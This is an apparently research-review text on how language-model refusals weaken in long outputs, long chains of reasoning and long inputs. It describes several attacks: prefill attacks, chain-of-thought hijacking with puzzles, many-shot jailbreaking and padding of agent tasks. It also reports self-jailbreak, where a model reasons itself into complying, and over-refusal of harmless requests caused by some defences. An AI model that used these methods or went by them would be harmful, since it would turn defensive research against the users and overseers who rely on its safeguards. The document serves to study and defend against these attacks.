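Greater depth may not be enough, because harmful output can start after a refusal. Lyu and colleagues cut off refusals at random points, added a short harmful passage and let the model continue. A Llama-2 model with ordinary refusal training produced harmful output 76.6% of the time when a 25-token passage followed a partial refusal and 75.3% when it came at the start, so the refusal made no noticeable difference. This fits poorly with Wolf and colleagues' theory, in which well-behaved text shifts a model back towards good behaviour.

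Recovery training reduced the attack success rate to 3.8% when the harmful passage came at the start of the reply, but only to 18.4% when it came after part of a refusal. When Lyu and colleagues trained the model on harmful passages at many positions, the success rate after a partial refusal fell to 2.7%. Training can evidently protect the middle of a reply if the training examples include harmful passages there, but this result comes from small models and passages of at most 100 tokens.

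In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) accept that training acts mainly near the start of an answer and try to make better use of the start. Their model writes a short assessment of what the user wants, then a decision to comply or refuse, then its reply. Reinforcement learning rewards the right decision. On attacks spread over several turns, the share of safe replies rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. The models also refused more harmless requests. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, refusals rose from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen3.

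Ma and colleagues then tested how far the decision protects the text after it. They forced the model to decide to refuse, placed the first few tokens of a genuine harmful reply after that decision, and let the model continue. In models that had the new format but not the training, a handful of harmful tokens removed most of the protection. Training helped Llama considerably but Qwen3 very little. After training, Llama's safety declined only gradually as the harmful text got longer. Every model eventually became less safe, even though its output contained a decision to refuse.

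### Using what the model still registers

Even when a model fails to stop, its internal state can still show that the text it is writing is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* tests this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal state. The probe distinguished harmful from harmless text with over 99.5% accuracy across several model families when applied at the inserted start-of-turn tokens described in the previous section. Refusal training has mostly taught models to refuse right after these tokens, which is probably why the signal is so clear there.

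The researchers used this finding to build two versions of a re-check. In both, the system pauses at intervals, such as every 100 tokens, and inserts the tokens into a temporary copy of the text. In the simpler version, the model then writes up to 20 more tokens in the copy. If these contain a refusal, the system ends the real reply with that refusal. Otherwise, it discards the copy and continues the reply. The other version applies the probe to the model's internal state and stops the reply if the probe detects harm.

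The table gives results for Gemma-2-9B. The middle column shows the range over the four lists of harmful requests. The right-hand column shows the average over four established attacks that use only the user's prompt, tested on 50 AdvBench requests.

| Defence | Refusal rate after 500 harmful tokens | Success rate of prompt attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0–1.3% | 76.5% |
| Training for deeper refusal | 47.0–61.3% | 62.5% |
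| Re-check with a short continuation | 79.2–93.6% | 19.5% |
| Re-check with a probe | 99.7–100% | 2.0% |
| Llama Guard 4, a separate classifier | 91.0–94.9% | 9.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, a separate classifier | 95.6–99.6% | 0.5% |

The probe kept its refusal rate near 100% at depths of up to 2,500 tokens. The short continuation needs no access to the model's internals, and it restored Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to at least 90%. The continuation works less well on models with weaker safety training. For Ministral-8B, it only reduced the average success rate of the prompt attacks from 98% to 60%, while the probe reduced it to 2%.

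A good separate classifier does about as well as the probe, but it is slower on long outputs because it has to process the whole text. For a 10,000-token reply, the classifier took nearly 500 milliseconds, while the probe took about 25 because it reuses computations the model has already done.

The near-perfect detection rates may overstate how well the probe works, because the harmful examples used to train it and the prefills used to test it came from the same jailbroken GPT model. The probe may partly have learned to recognise that model's style. The results on prompt attacks are better evidence, because the tested model wrote the harmful text itself. But those results got worse after further training on harmless instructions. After 500 steps, one of the four attacks succeeded against Gemma 50% of the time with the probe running.

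The probe rarely raised false alarms on harmless text, flagging at most 1.8% of questions on seven ordinary benchmarks and 0.4% of XSTest prompts. The short continuation flagged 6.2% of XSTest prompts. These figures count only alarms from the re-checks, not the model's own refusals of harmless prompts. The researchers measured false alarms at depths of up to 600 tokens, so the results are weak evidence about very long runs. A run of ten million tokens with a check every 100 tokens has 100,000 checks. If each check had an independent one-in-100,000 chance of a false alarm, 63% of such runs would be stopped by one. For a long-running agent, an alarm might therefore have to trigger a closer look instead of ending the run. Some harmful text can also appear before the next check, which matters more if the model is about to use a tool.

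### The step from reasoning to answer

In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found that some reasoning models lose their tendency to refuse between the start of their chain of thought and the start of their answer.

Yin and colleagues also used a linear probe, but trained theirs to predict whether the model would refuse. For an internal state h, the refusal score is σ(w·h + b), where w and b are learned and σ converts the result to a probability. In open reasoning models with poor safety records, the score rose as the model worked through a harmful request, then stayed about as high as in well-behaved models. It collapsed at the last few tokens before the answer, a fixed sequence that closes the reasoning. They call this the refusal cliff. In refusal dilution, by contrast, the signal weakens gradually as harmless reasoning accumulates. Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning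 model and Qwen3-Thinking had little or no cliff.

The high score during the reasoning doesn't prove that the model was going to refuse, because the probe may respond partly to the topic. Its refusal examples came from a list of harmful requests, and its other examples came from ordinary conversations. Changing the model gives better evidence. Yin and colleagues looked at attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, and found a small group that lowered the refusal score at the cliff. Switching off 3% of these heads reduced the attack success rate to below 10%. This is hard to use as a fix because it can damage unrelated abilities.

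Training seems more practical. Yin and colleagues trained two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on the 700 examples, out of 40,000, with the largest drops. The 8B model's attack success rate on a standard benchmark fell from 32.0% to 5.0%, compared with 2.5% after training on the full set. On a harder benchmark, the 7B model's rate fell from 38.0% to 6.0% with the selected examples and to 1.0% with all of them.

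*Any-Depth Alignment* also tested the 7B model. Asking it for a short continuation was not very effective, but the probe still detected nearly all of the harmful text. Both studies suggest that this model has the information it needs to refuse but often doesn't use it.

### Most users cannot write into the reply

Most chatbot users can't prefill a model's answer, but anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) found prefills effective against all the major open-weight models. Some large reasoning models resisted generic prefills but not ones tailored to them.

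Companies that host their own models can disallow prefilling. In October 2025, Anthropic's documentation still recommended it to developers for controlling the format of a reply, provided that extended thinking was off. By April 2026, Claude 4.6 and later models no longer supported it, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a note from Agno, which makes software for building agents.

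Newer Claude models also guard against changes to the earlier conversation. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, Opus 5.5 always reasons before it replies, and the system checks whether anything before a block of reasoning has changed since the model wrote that block. By default, the check applies only to newer accounts, but for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 it applies to every account, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. Separate safety classifiers can also decline requests.

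These measures make it harder to put harmful text into a reply, but an attacker may be able to get the model to write the opening itself. Many prompt attacks search for wording that makes the model begin with something like "Sure, here is". Random sampling can also be enough to produce harmful replies. Qi and colleagues tried different sampling settings on Llama-2-7B-Chat and obtained harmful replies to 54.9% of requests without writing any part of the reply themselves. After recovery training, the figure was 11.3%. Newer models resist repeated sampling better. Ma and colleagues drew twelve samples per request from Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 in their format, and at most 9% of requests produced any harmful replies.

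The total risk of a long output depends on how often harm begins and how often the model then stops. Prefill experiments measure only how often it stops, not how often a long, harmless answer turns harmful by itself. A model might also react differently to its own mistakes than to text from a jailbroken GPT model. But these experiments do show that one early failure can lead to thousands of harmful tokens, so a model that rarely starts producing harmful text can still do a lot of damage when it does.

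Blocking prefills also stops outside researchers from running this test. The Claude results in *Any-Depth Alignment* are for Sonnet 4, which came out in May 2025. Only Anthropic can readily measure how often the newest Claude models recover once a long answer has gone wrong.

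## Does longer reasoning make a model safer or easier to jailbreak?

Longer reasoning can do either. It usually helps a model follow a clear rule that an attacker wants it to break, but it helps much less when the model has to judge whether a request is harmful. An attacker can also sometimes fill the extra reasoning with material that makes a refusal less likely.

### Clear rules and unclear ones

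Inference-time compute is the computation a model uses to produce an answer, as opposed to the computation used to train it. In a reasoning model, much of it goes into the chain of thought. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini resist attacks better when they reason for longer, without training the models against those attacks.

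In one set of tests, models had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore everything between two markers, where the attacker could write anything. One attack filled this space with solved problems that all had the answer 42, to try to make the model answer 42 too. The attack worked more often with more examples, but for any fixed number of examples, its success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. The results were similar when the researchers hid instructions in a web page that the model had to read.

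A little reasoning sometimes helped the attacker. When the goal was to make the model give seven times the correct answer, the attack failed at the lowest levels of reasoning, probably because the model couldn't yet work out what the examples had in common. Its success rate rose with slightly more reasoning, then fell as reasoning increased further.

For harmful requests, however, an automated attacker that could reword each request up to 25 times succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. It often did this by removing the harmful intent, so that answering was no longer clearly wrong. In a related test, o1 refused to explain how to plagiarise academic work without getting caught, but described common methods in general terms when asked how people had done it in the past. The automated grader counted this as a failure, although Zaremba and colleagues saw nothing illegal in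 the answer. Longer reasoning won't resolve whether an answer breaks the rules if people disagree about it.

More reasoning did help the model resist harmful requests when the attacks were fixed in advance. The researchers combined 35 published jailbreaks with 60 harmful requests and scored the worst 10% of replies to each request. This score improved almost steadily as reasoning increased. Forty human testers also found o1-preview harder to break when it reasoned more, though they did not know how much reasoning it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels, about 16 at each of the middle three, and 22.6 at the highest.

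These results come from changing a setting, so they don't mean that a longer chain of thought is safer than a shorter one at the same setting. At every setting except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on the longest 5% of chains than on chains of median length. Zaremba and colleagues call this "nerd sniping" and suspect that the model gets stuck in unproductive loops. Another possible explanation is that a confusing prompt causes both the long chain and the failure. Attackers can also make a model think less. A prompt that did this made attacks considerably more successful against o1-mini, though it was less effective against o1-preview.

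### When someone can read the reasoning

Wu and colleagues ran similar tests on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and controlled the length of the reasoning directly by giving each run a budget of between 100 and 16,000 tokens. When the model reached the budget, a program ended the reasoning and prompted it for the final answer. If the model started to finish early, the program added the word "Wait" so that the reasoning would continue.

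Longer reasoning helped against two kinds of attack, judging by final answers alone. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, ignored about 35% of planted instructions with a budget of 100 tokens and about 75% with 16,000. The rate at which it kept a secret in its instructions rose from around 60% to 80%. Longer reasoning did not clearly help with harmful requests, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every budget. It probably helped against planted instructions because the prompts in that test told the model not to follow other instructions in the data, which gave it a clear rule to apply.

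The results reversed when Wu and colleagues judged the reasoning instead of the answer. By this measure, the robustness of R1-Qwen-14B against planted instructions fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000. Its robustness against attempts to extract secrets fell by roughly 60 points, and robustness against harmful requests fell by 20 to 40 points across the models. All three declines are in the direction the 1 − (1 − p)^L bound predicts.

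A planted instruction that appears only in the reasoning usually does no damage, so the fall from 90% to below 20% is less alarming than it looks. The smaller fall on harmful requests may matter more, because anyone who can read a bomb recipe in the reasoning doesn't need the final answer.

Companies can hide the reasoning from users, but this doesn't fully solve the problem. In a competition run by the security company Gray Swan, participants got both o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal hidden reasoning at least ten times, in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Hidden reasoning can also trigger actions. Wu and colleagues told models that they could call tools while reasoning, then tested them against planted instructions to make unsafe calls. The robustness of a Phi-4 reasoning model fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning budget grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens. This evidence is preliminary, because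 the models had no real tools and wrote out the calls as text.

### A harmful request behind a long puzzle

In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue that long reasoning can weaken refusals even when only the final answer is scored. They first tested s1-32B, an open reasoning model, on 100 harmful requests. It complied with 27% when they cut its reasoning to a short placeholder, 51% when it reasoned normally, and 80% when the prompt encouraged unusually long reasoning.

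Their attack combines a harmful request with a difficult but harmless puzzle. The target model often spends more than five minutes on the puzzle before it reaches the request. A second model writes the prompts and revises them based on the target's responses. On 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, the attack succeeded far more often than three earlier attacks designed for reasoning models.

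| Target model | Best of three earlier attacks | Chain-of-Thought Hijacking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 65% | 94% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 66% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22% | 94% |

To find out why, Zhao and colleagues examined Qwen3-14B, whose internal state is open to inspection. At each layer, the model represents a token as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these vectors over harmful requests and over harmless ones, then subtracted the second average from the first. The result is called the refusal direction. If v is that direction scaled to length 1 and h is the model's current internal state, the refusal component is

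R = ⟨h, v⟩

which measures how far the state points in the refusal direction. Removing this component, by replacing h with h − Rv, raised the success rate of harmful requests from 11% to 91%. Adding the refusal direction while the model handled harmless requests reduced its compliance from 94% to 1%. The direction therefore has a strong causal effect on refusals in this model.

The researchers then measured R after different amounts of puzzle-solving. They cut the middle out of one 47,000-token chain of thought to make shorter versions, down to 1,000 tokens. In the later layers, R fell as the chain got longer for harmful requests but hardly changed for harmless ones. This gradual decline is refusal dilution. GPT-OSS-20B showed a weaker version of the same pattern between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens.

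The proposed cause is that each attention head divides a fixed total weight among the earlier tokens. If a head spread its weight evenly, a 50-token request would get 4.8% of it alongside 1,000 tokens of puzzle-solving, but only 0.1% alongside 47,000. Real heads are far more selective, so Zhao and colleagues measured the ratio of attention on the harmful part of the prompt to attention on the puzzle part. It fell from 0.190 after 1,000 tokens of reasoning to 0.158 after 4,000.

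That is a drop of 17%, which suggests that, within the prompt, the model's attention shifts from the request towards the puzzle. This is not quite the dilution that the theory describes. The ratio doesn't include the reasoning tokens, so if they only took attention away from the prompt as a whole, both halves of the ratio would shrink in proportion and it would stay the same.

Finally, the researchers identified the attention heads where this shift was strongest and switched some of them off. This reduced R more than switching off the same number of random heads, and heads in layers 15 to 23 had a larger effect than later ones. This shows that these heads help to maintain the refusal signal, but it doesn't establish that long reasoning weakens refusals through them. The researchers also measured the size of R, not the number of harmful answers.

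### Length, puzzle or persistence?

The attack with success rates of 94% to 100% combines long reasoning, a puzzle and repeated revision, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

The most direct evidence against length as the main cause is a test on GPT-5-mini, which lets users set its reasoning effort. The attack succeeded on 72% of requests at minimal effort, 76% at low and 68% at high. These are 36, 38 and 34 successes out of 50 requests, so the differences could easily be chance. If length were the main cause, success should have increased with effort. However, Zhao and colleagues point out that effort and the length of the visible reasoning are related but separate, and a hard puzzle might lead to long reasoning at any setting.

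The best evidence that length itself matters is the fall in R on Qwen3-14B, because the prompt stayed the same while the amount of reasoning varied. The s1-32B result also seems to support this, since there was no puzzle, but the condition with the longest reasoning used a different prompt, and telling a model to work through a request at length may encourage it to comply. When Wu and colleagues extended the reasoning without changing the prompt, their models refused about as many harmful requests as before.

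The puzzle may work partly by making the request less recognisable, or even less harmful. In one published jailbreak of GPT-5, the attacker wanted ways to stop a child labourer from talking to law enforcement. The model replied with a story about a warehouse supervisor who sits in on an inspector's conversation with an apprentice and keeps it away from trade secrets. A judge who knows the original goal can see a connection, but much of the story would be normal in a company's confidentiality training. Zaremba and colleagues had the same problem with reworded requests.

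Repeated revision also raises the success rate. If a single prompt worked 30% of the time and attempts were independent, at least one of ten attempts would succeed for 97% of requests. A success rate near 100% after many revisions is therefore a poor measure of how often one prompt works. A fair test of length would compare short and long puzzles with the same disguise and number of revisions.

### Self-jailbreak

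A model can also jailbreak itself without any puzzle. In a self-jailbreak, it recognises a request as harmful and then reasons itself into complying. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that identifies a question about building a bomb as harmful, then supposes that the user could be a student and answers it.

To see how common this is, they gave several reasoning models 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak attempts. One AI judge decided whether each answer was harmful, and another whether the model had identified the risk in its reasoning. Self-jailbreak accounted for nearly 80% of the unsafe answers they analysed, and for 93.7% of those from DeepSeek-R1. In the other unsafe answers, the model had not identified the risk.

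In 57% to 59% of self-jailbreaks, depending on the model, the reasoning treated a warning as enough to justify answering. In another 37% to 41%, it reinterpreted the user's purpose as harmless. The remaining 2% to 5% involved faulty logic, usually when the prompt contained complicated or contradictory conditions. These are shares of failures, so they don't show how often a model complies after identifying a risk. A model could identify nearly every harmful request, refuse nearly all of them, and still have self-jailbreak as its main type of failure.

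Mao and colleagues propose a training method called Chain-of-Guardrail, in which a model repairs its own faulty reasoning and then trains on the result. In one version, the model keeps the passage where it recognised the risk and rewrites the analysis and plan that followed. In the other, it keeps the faulty reasoning and adds a self-check after it. Training in this second version applies only to the self-check and the answer, so the model learns to recover from bad reasoning without learning to produce it. This resembles the recovery training of Qi and colleagues, except that the faulty text is reasoning instead of a harmful answer.

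The table shows the results for Qwen3-32B. SafeKey is an earlier method that trains models on examples of safe reasoning.

| Training | Average attack success rate on five safety tests | Average score on four reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra safety training | 39.8% | 85.8 |
| SafeKey | 9.6% | 75.0 |
| Chain-of-Guardrail, rewritten reasoning | 6.1% | 84.9 |
| Chain-of-Guardrail, added self-check | 9.9% | 83.6 |

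The method greatly reduced harmful answers with little loss of the model's ability in mathematics, science and coding. The model may also refuse more harmless requests, which tests of those abilities can't detect.

### Does the reasoning change the outcome?

The reasoning in a self-jailbreak might only justify an outcome that was already likely, rather than change it. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested this on Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. A linear probe, applied to the model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning, predicted whether the model would refuse. Its balanced accuracy was between 76% and 88%, where guessing would give 50%.

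The researchers also cut chains of thought off at various points and generated eight continuations from each cut. If q is the share of continuations that end in a refusal, 4q(1 − q) measures how undecided the outcome is. It equals 1 for an even split and 0 if all continuations agree. After the first fifth of the reasoning, the average of this measure was already below 0.2 for every model. For comparison, a 95% chance of refusal gives 0.19.

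The text often looked less settled than this, with between 15% and 34% of chains switching at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. Ri and colleagues generated 100 answers from just before each switch and 100 from just after it, and found no significant difference for 71% to 92% of the switches. Some apparent self-jailbreaks may therefore be only changes in wording. But when a switch had a significant effect, it nearly always moved the answers in the direction the text suggested.

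Turning reasoning on or off left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts. Where it made a difference, no model improved on both harmful and harmless requests. Reasoning made three of the models more compliant overall but made GPT-OSS-20B refuse more often.

In an experiment on a different model, the chain of thought played a larger role. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) took 100 harmful requests that an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 always refused. They then steered the model by pushing its internal state away from the refusal direction, and varied what happened to the reasoning.

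| Steering | Chain of thought | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original, kept fixed | 39% |
| Yes | Removed | 70% |
| Yes | Written again during steering | 94% |
| No | Copied from a steered run | 48% |

The original reasoning evidently helped the model refuse, since steering was much less effective while it was present. Removing the reasoning could itself account for part of the rise to 70%, because the table has no run with both steering and reasoning removed. The last row is clearer, because a chain of thought copied from another run turned almost half of the refusals into compliance without any steering. A single direction in the internal state therefore does not fully explain this model's refusals.

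The two studies are compatible. A model may normally write reasoning that fits its initial tendency, which makes the outcome predictable from the first token. If something causes the model to write different reasoning, the outcome could still change. Ri and colleagues used fixed prompts, whereas a hijacking attack keeps revising the prompt until the model writes reasoning that leads to compliance.

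Ri and colleagues also tested defences meant to make models reason more carefully about safety. The attack success rates are so high because they chose difficult prompts. The table gives one example for each model.

| Model and defence | Compliance with harmful requests | Refusal of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ThinkSafe | 86.9% → 30.9% | 6.0% → 44.6% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think, *RAPO* | 70.6% → 17.7% | 21.2% → 49.9% |
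| Phi-4-Reasoning, SafePath | 47.3% → 31.9% | 38.5% → 71.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, STAR-1 | 26.5% → 71.7% | 44.9% → 14.8% |

SafePath inserts a short safety reminder at the start of the reasoning, and the other three methods retrain the model. In the first three rows, the model became safer largely by refusing more requests of all kinds. STAR-1 had the opposite effect on GPT-OSS-20B. SafeKey, which did well in the tests by Mao and colleagues, raised Qwen3-8B's refusals of harmless requests from 6% to 28%. Chain-of-Guardrail may or may not have the same problem, because this comparison did not include it.

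### Comparisons across models

Larger comparisons show that reasoning affects the safety of different models differently. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested 32 open models, including ten that can answer with or without reasoning. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, four of these ten gave unsafe responses 16.3% of the time with reasoning and 9.3% without. But a response counted as unsafe if either the reasoning or the answer was harmful. With reasoning, the answers alone were unsafe in 10.8% of cases, so most of the gap came from harmful text in the reasoning. Reasoning raised the rate of unsafe responses from 7.0% to 21.9% for Qwen3-32B, but lowered it from 14.9% to 12.3% for GLM-4.5-Air.

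Reasoning helped more clearly against harmful prefills. With the strongest prefills, GPT-OSS-120B gave unsafe responses to 35.2% of AdvBench requests without reasoning and to none with it. In nine reasoning models tested on SORRY-Bench, the same attack produced harmful reasoning in 26.0% of cases but harmful answers in 16.6%. Li and colleagues found examples in which the model generated text questioning the prefill and then changed course. Reasoning can therefore help a model recover from a harmful prefill, which models rarely do without it.

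*SafeRBench* tested 19 reasoning models on 1,128 harmful queries and compared versions of Qwen3 with reasoning turned on and off. Reasoning made the smallest version (0.6 billion parameters) riskier, mid-sized versions safer, and the largest version (235 billion) riskier. *SafeRBench* attributes the last result to a tendency to help at all costs, which led the largest model to treat malicious requests as reasonable assumptions.

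The benchmark's correlation of −0.53 between response length and answer risk compares models with one another. It measures length with a complexity score, √(T × T/S), where T is the number of tokens and S the number of sentences. The relationship is loose. Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-30B-A3B had the two highest complexity scores, 51.3 and 50.3, but on a scale of answer risk from 0 to 100, Qwen3-0.6B scored 65.4, nearly the worst result, and Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 3.2, the best. Answer risk correlated much more strongly with how often a model recognised the user's intent, at about −0.95.

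Very short reasoning may not have the same effect as no reasoning. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) limited the reasoning of three DeepSeek-R1 models to 1,024 tokens, then kept lowering the limit. On StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, attack success fell fairly steadily as the limit tightened and was lowest with no reasoning. On the jailbreaks in WildJailbreak, attack success stayed high between 1,024 and 32 tokens and dropped sharply only when the reasoning had almost disappeared. Wu and colleagues found flat results on harmful requests, but they never went below 100 tokens, so they could have missed a similar drop.

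### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different kinds of tasks. An agent told to ignore instructions in emails only needs to notice that an instruction came from an email. Longer reasoning gives it more time to check, and both studies that varied the amount of reasoning found that more of it helped. Whether a question about past plagiarism is harmful, however, depends on the purpose of the question and how detailed the answer is. For requests like this, more reasoning can produce better arguments that the request is harmful or that it is harmless.

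Extra reasoning can also help a model recognize a harmful request. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested GPT-OSS-120B on harmful requests whose parts were scattered through a long input, so the model first had to work out what the request was. It gave safe responses 27.0% of the time at low reasoning effort, 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high.

The content of a model's reasoning seems to matter more than its length. *RAPO* found that the share of reasoning about safety was significantly higher in successful refusals than in jailbroken responses, and that this share fell as attacks became more complex. A 10,000-token chain of thought with 1% on safety would contain 100 tokens of safety reasoning, while a 500-token chain with 40% would contain 200. Attacks that use long puzzles add thousands of steps in which the model has little reason to think about the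 request, so the chance of it stopping at each step may be close to zero.

A company that raises its agent's reasoning effort can therefore expect the agent to resist planted instructions better, if it has clear rules about which instructions to follow. The company shouldn't expect the agent to refuse many more harmful requests. If users can read the reasoning, or the agent can call tools while it reasons, the company also has to test the reasoning, because the agent may reveal harmful information or make a harmful tool call before it gives an answer that looks safe.

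### Newer models

The original hijacking tests used models from 2025, and no one appears to have published an independent replication on the leading models of late 2026. The 94% success rate against Claude Sonnet 4 may no longer be representative, particularly because the researchers disclosed the attack to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI before publishing it.

The closest evidence on newer models comes from tests of other attacks. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) ran four families of automated jailbreaks on 7,826 harmful goals and counted a success only if at least four of five AI judges agreed. The most successful family, which repeatedly branches and revises its prompts, succeeded on 5.0% of goals against Claude Fable 5, 8.5% against Opus 4.8 and 8.8% against Fable 5.1. The attacks, goals and judging all differed from those behind the 94% figure,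 so these lower rates don't show how well the newer models would resist a long puzzle.

Newer models were not consistently safer either. In a subset of attacks that allowed a direct comparison of all three models, 2.7% succeeded against Fable 5 and 8.2% against its successor, Fable 5.1. The difference came mainly from prompts that used persuasion.

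## Can a model recognise a harmful request in a long input?

An agent's input grows to include its own output and tool results, so after a few hours the user's request may be one sentence among several hundred thousand tokens.

Models usually still refuse a harmful request that appears in one piece in a long input, though the surrounding text changes how often some models refuse. They do much worse when they have to put the request together themselves.

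### Many-shot jailbreaking

A model's context window is the most text it can take in at once. During 2023, the largest windows grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million, which made a new attack practical. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker writes a fake conversation in which an assistant complies with one harmful request after another, then adds the real request at the end. Each fake exchange is called a shot. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) reported that five shots had no effect on Claude 2.0, while 256 worked consistently.

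The attack followed a power law. For n shots,

−E[log P(harmful reply)] = C n^−α + K

where C sets the starting point, α sets how quickly extra shots take effect, and K is a floor. Take C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0 as an example. The typical probability of a given harmful reply is then 0.03% with one shot, 14% with 16 and 61% with 256.

Anil and colleagues found similar curves on harmless tasks such as trivia questions. The attack therefore probably relies on in-context learning, a model's ordinary ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. Larger models learned faster from the examples, which made them more vulnerable.

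Safety training raised C but left α about the same. In the example, if C doubled, the attacker would need four times as many shots, but the attack would still work. Training on many-shot attacks had the same limited effect. A simple warning before and after the prompt worked better, reducing the success rate of one 205-shot attack from 61% to 2%, but Anil and colleagues did not settle how much the warning reduces the model's usefulness.

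Later work suggests that training can achieve more. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 examples, including many-shot attacks that ended in a proper refusal. They also assumed that the system removes the special markers between the user's text and the model's, so an attacker has to invent substitutes. With both measures, extra shots no longer helped the attacker on three of four test sets and helped less on the fourth. The model also refused fewer harmless requests than before.

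The length of the training examples may explain the disagreement. Anil and colleagues trained on attacks of up to 10 shots and tested with up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 65 shots and tested with at most 48, so they never tested the model beyond the lengths it was trained on. They project that it would start to fail on one test set at about 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens. Similarly, when models were trained to recover from harmful prefills, the protection faded at depths the training hadn't covered.

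Harmful examples may not be necessary for a many-shot attack. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025), Kim, Lee and colleagues filled the context windows of Llama and Qwen models with up to 128,000 tokens of different kinds of text. Total length mattered more than the number of examples. On the Llama models, harmless questions and answers worked at least as well as harmful ones, and meaningless placeholder text could work too. The attack in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) also uses harmless text, in this case on the same topic as the request.

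However, most of Kim and colleagues' prompts also began with an instruction to misbehave. With a safe instruction, the models largely resisted until the input approached its maximum length. Attack success typically peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again near the limit. These results show that long filler can make another attack more effective, but they are weaker evidence that filler is dangerous by itself.

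### Padding an agent's task

*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested how padding affects agents. It used AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks with simulated tools, and chose the version of each task that gives step-by-step instructions and names the first tool to call. All the models could complete these tasks without padding, so planning ability should not have limited the results.

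The researchers then added up to 200,000 tokens of padding before or after the task description. The padding was random tokens, fiction, articles on a related topic, or descriptions of other tasks. An AI judge looked for refusals, and the agent's progress on each task was scored against a fixed list of criteria. The table shows the results for different lengths of random padding placed after the task description.

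| Model and context window | Refusal of harmful tasks | Completion of harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, 1 million tokens | Rose from about 5% to about 40% | Fell from about 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast, 2 million | Fell from about 80% to 10% or 40% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, 128,000 | Fell slightly, then jumped near the limit | Fell by about 10 points |
| GPT-5, 400,000 | Stayed very high | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, not tested beyond |

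Grok 4 Fast has two figures because the paper's abstract gives a refusal rate of about 10% at 200,000 tokens, while its results section reports that the rate halved.

The refusal rates of GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast moved in opposite directions as length increased, so testers can't assume that length affects one model the way it affects another. Applying the same length correction to both models' short-test scores would give a wrong result for at least one of them.

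The refusal rate alone is also a poor measure of danger. Grok 4 Fast refused less at 200,000 tokens, but at that length it could not complete even harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano refused more, but Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. With 800,000 tokens of padding, it refused less than at 200,000 but performed even worse. A model would be most dangerous if it stopped refusing while it could still do the work. DeepSeek-V3.1 came closest, since its scores on harmful tasks rose somewhat with up to 50,000 tokens of padding.

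In both models tested with padding before and after the task, performance fell faster when the padding came after. This is a concern for long runs, where the instructions usually come first and everything else accumulates after them. GPT-4.1-nano completed more harmful work when the padding was fiction than with any other kind, and the least when the padding described other tasks, so tests with random tokens may not predict how models behave with real tool results.

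Some refusals also came too late, after the agent had made at least one tool call. These were a small share of refusals, but longer padding increased that share, especially for Grok 4 Fast. For example, an agent that searches for a victim's details and then declines to send the threatening message still counts as having refused.

### Requests in fragments

The prompts in the padding experiments always stated the harmful task openly. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* tests prompts in which no single passage states it. The researchers split each of 100 harmful requests from AdvBench into two to four fragments and ended the prompt with a neutral instruction to combine the information. Some sets of fragments only needed joining, some formed a chain, and some required the model to infer a missing link. As a control, they inserted each request in one piece.

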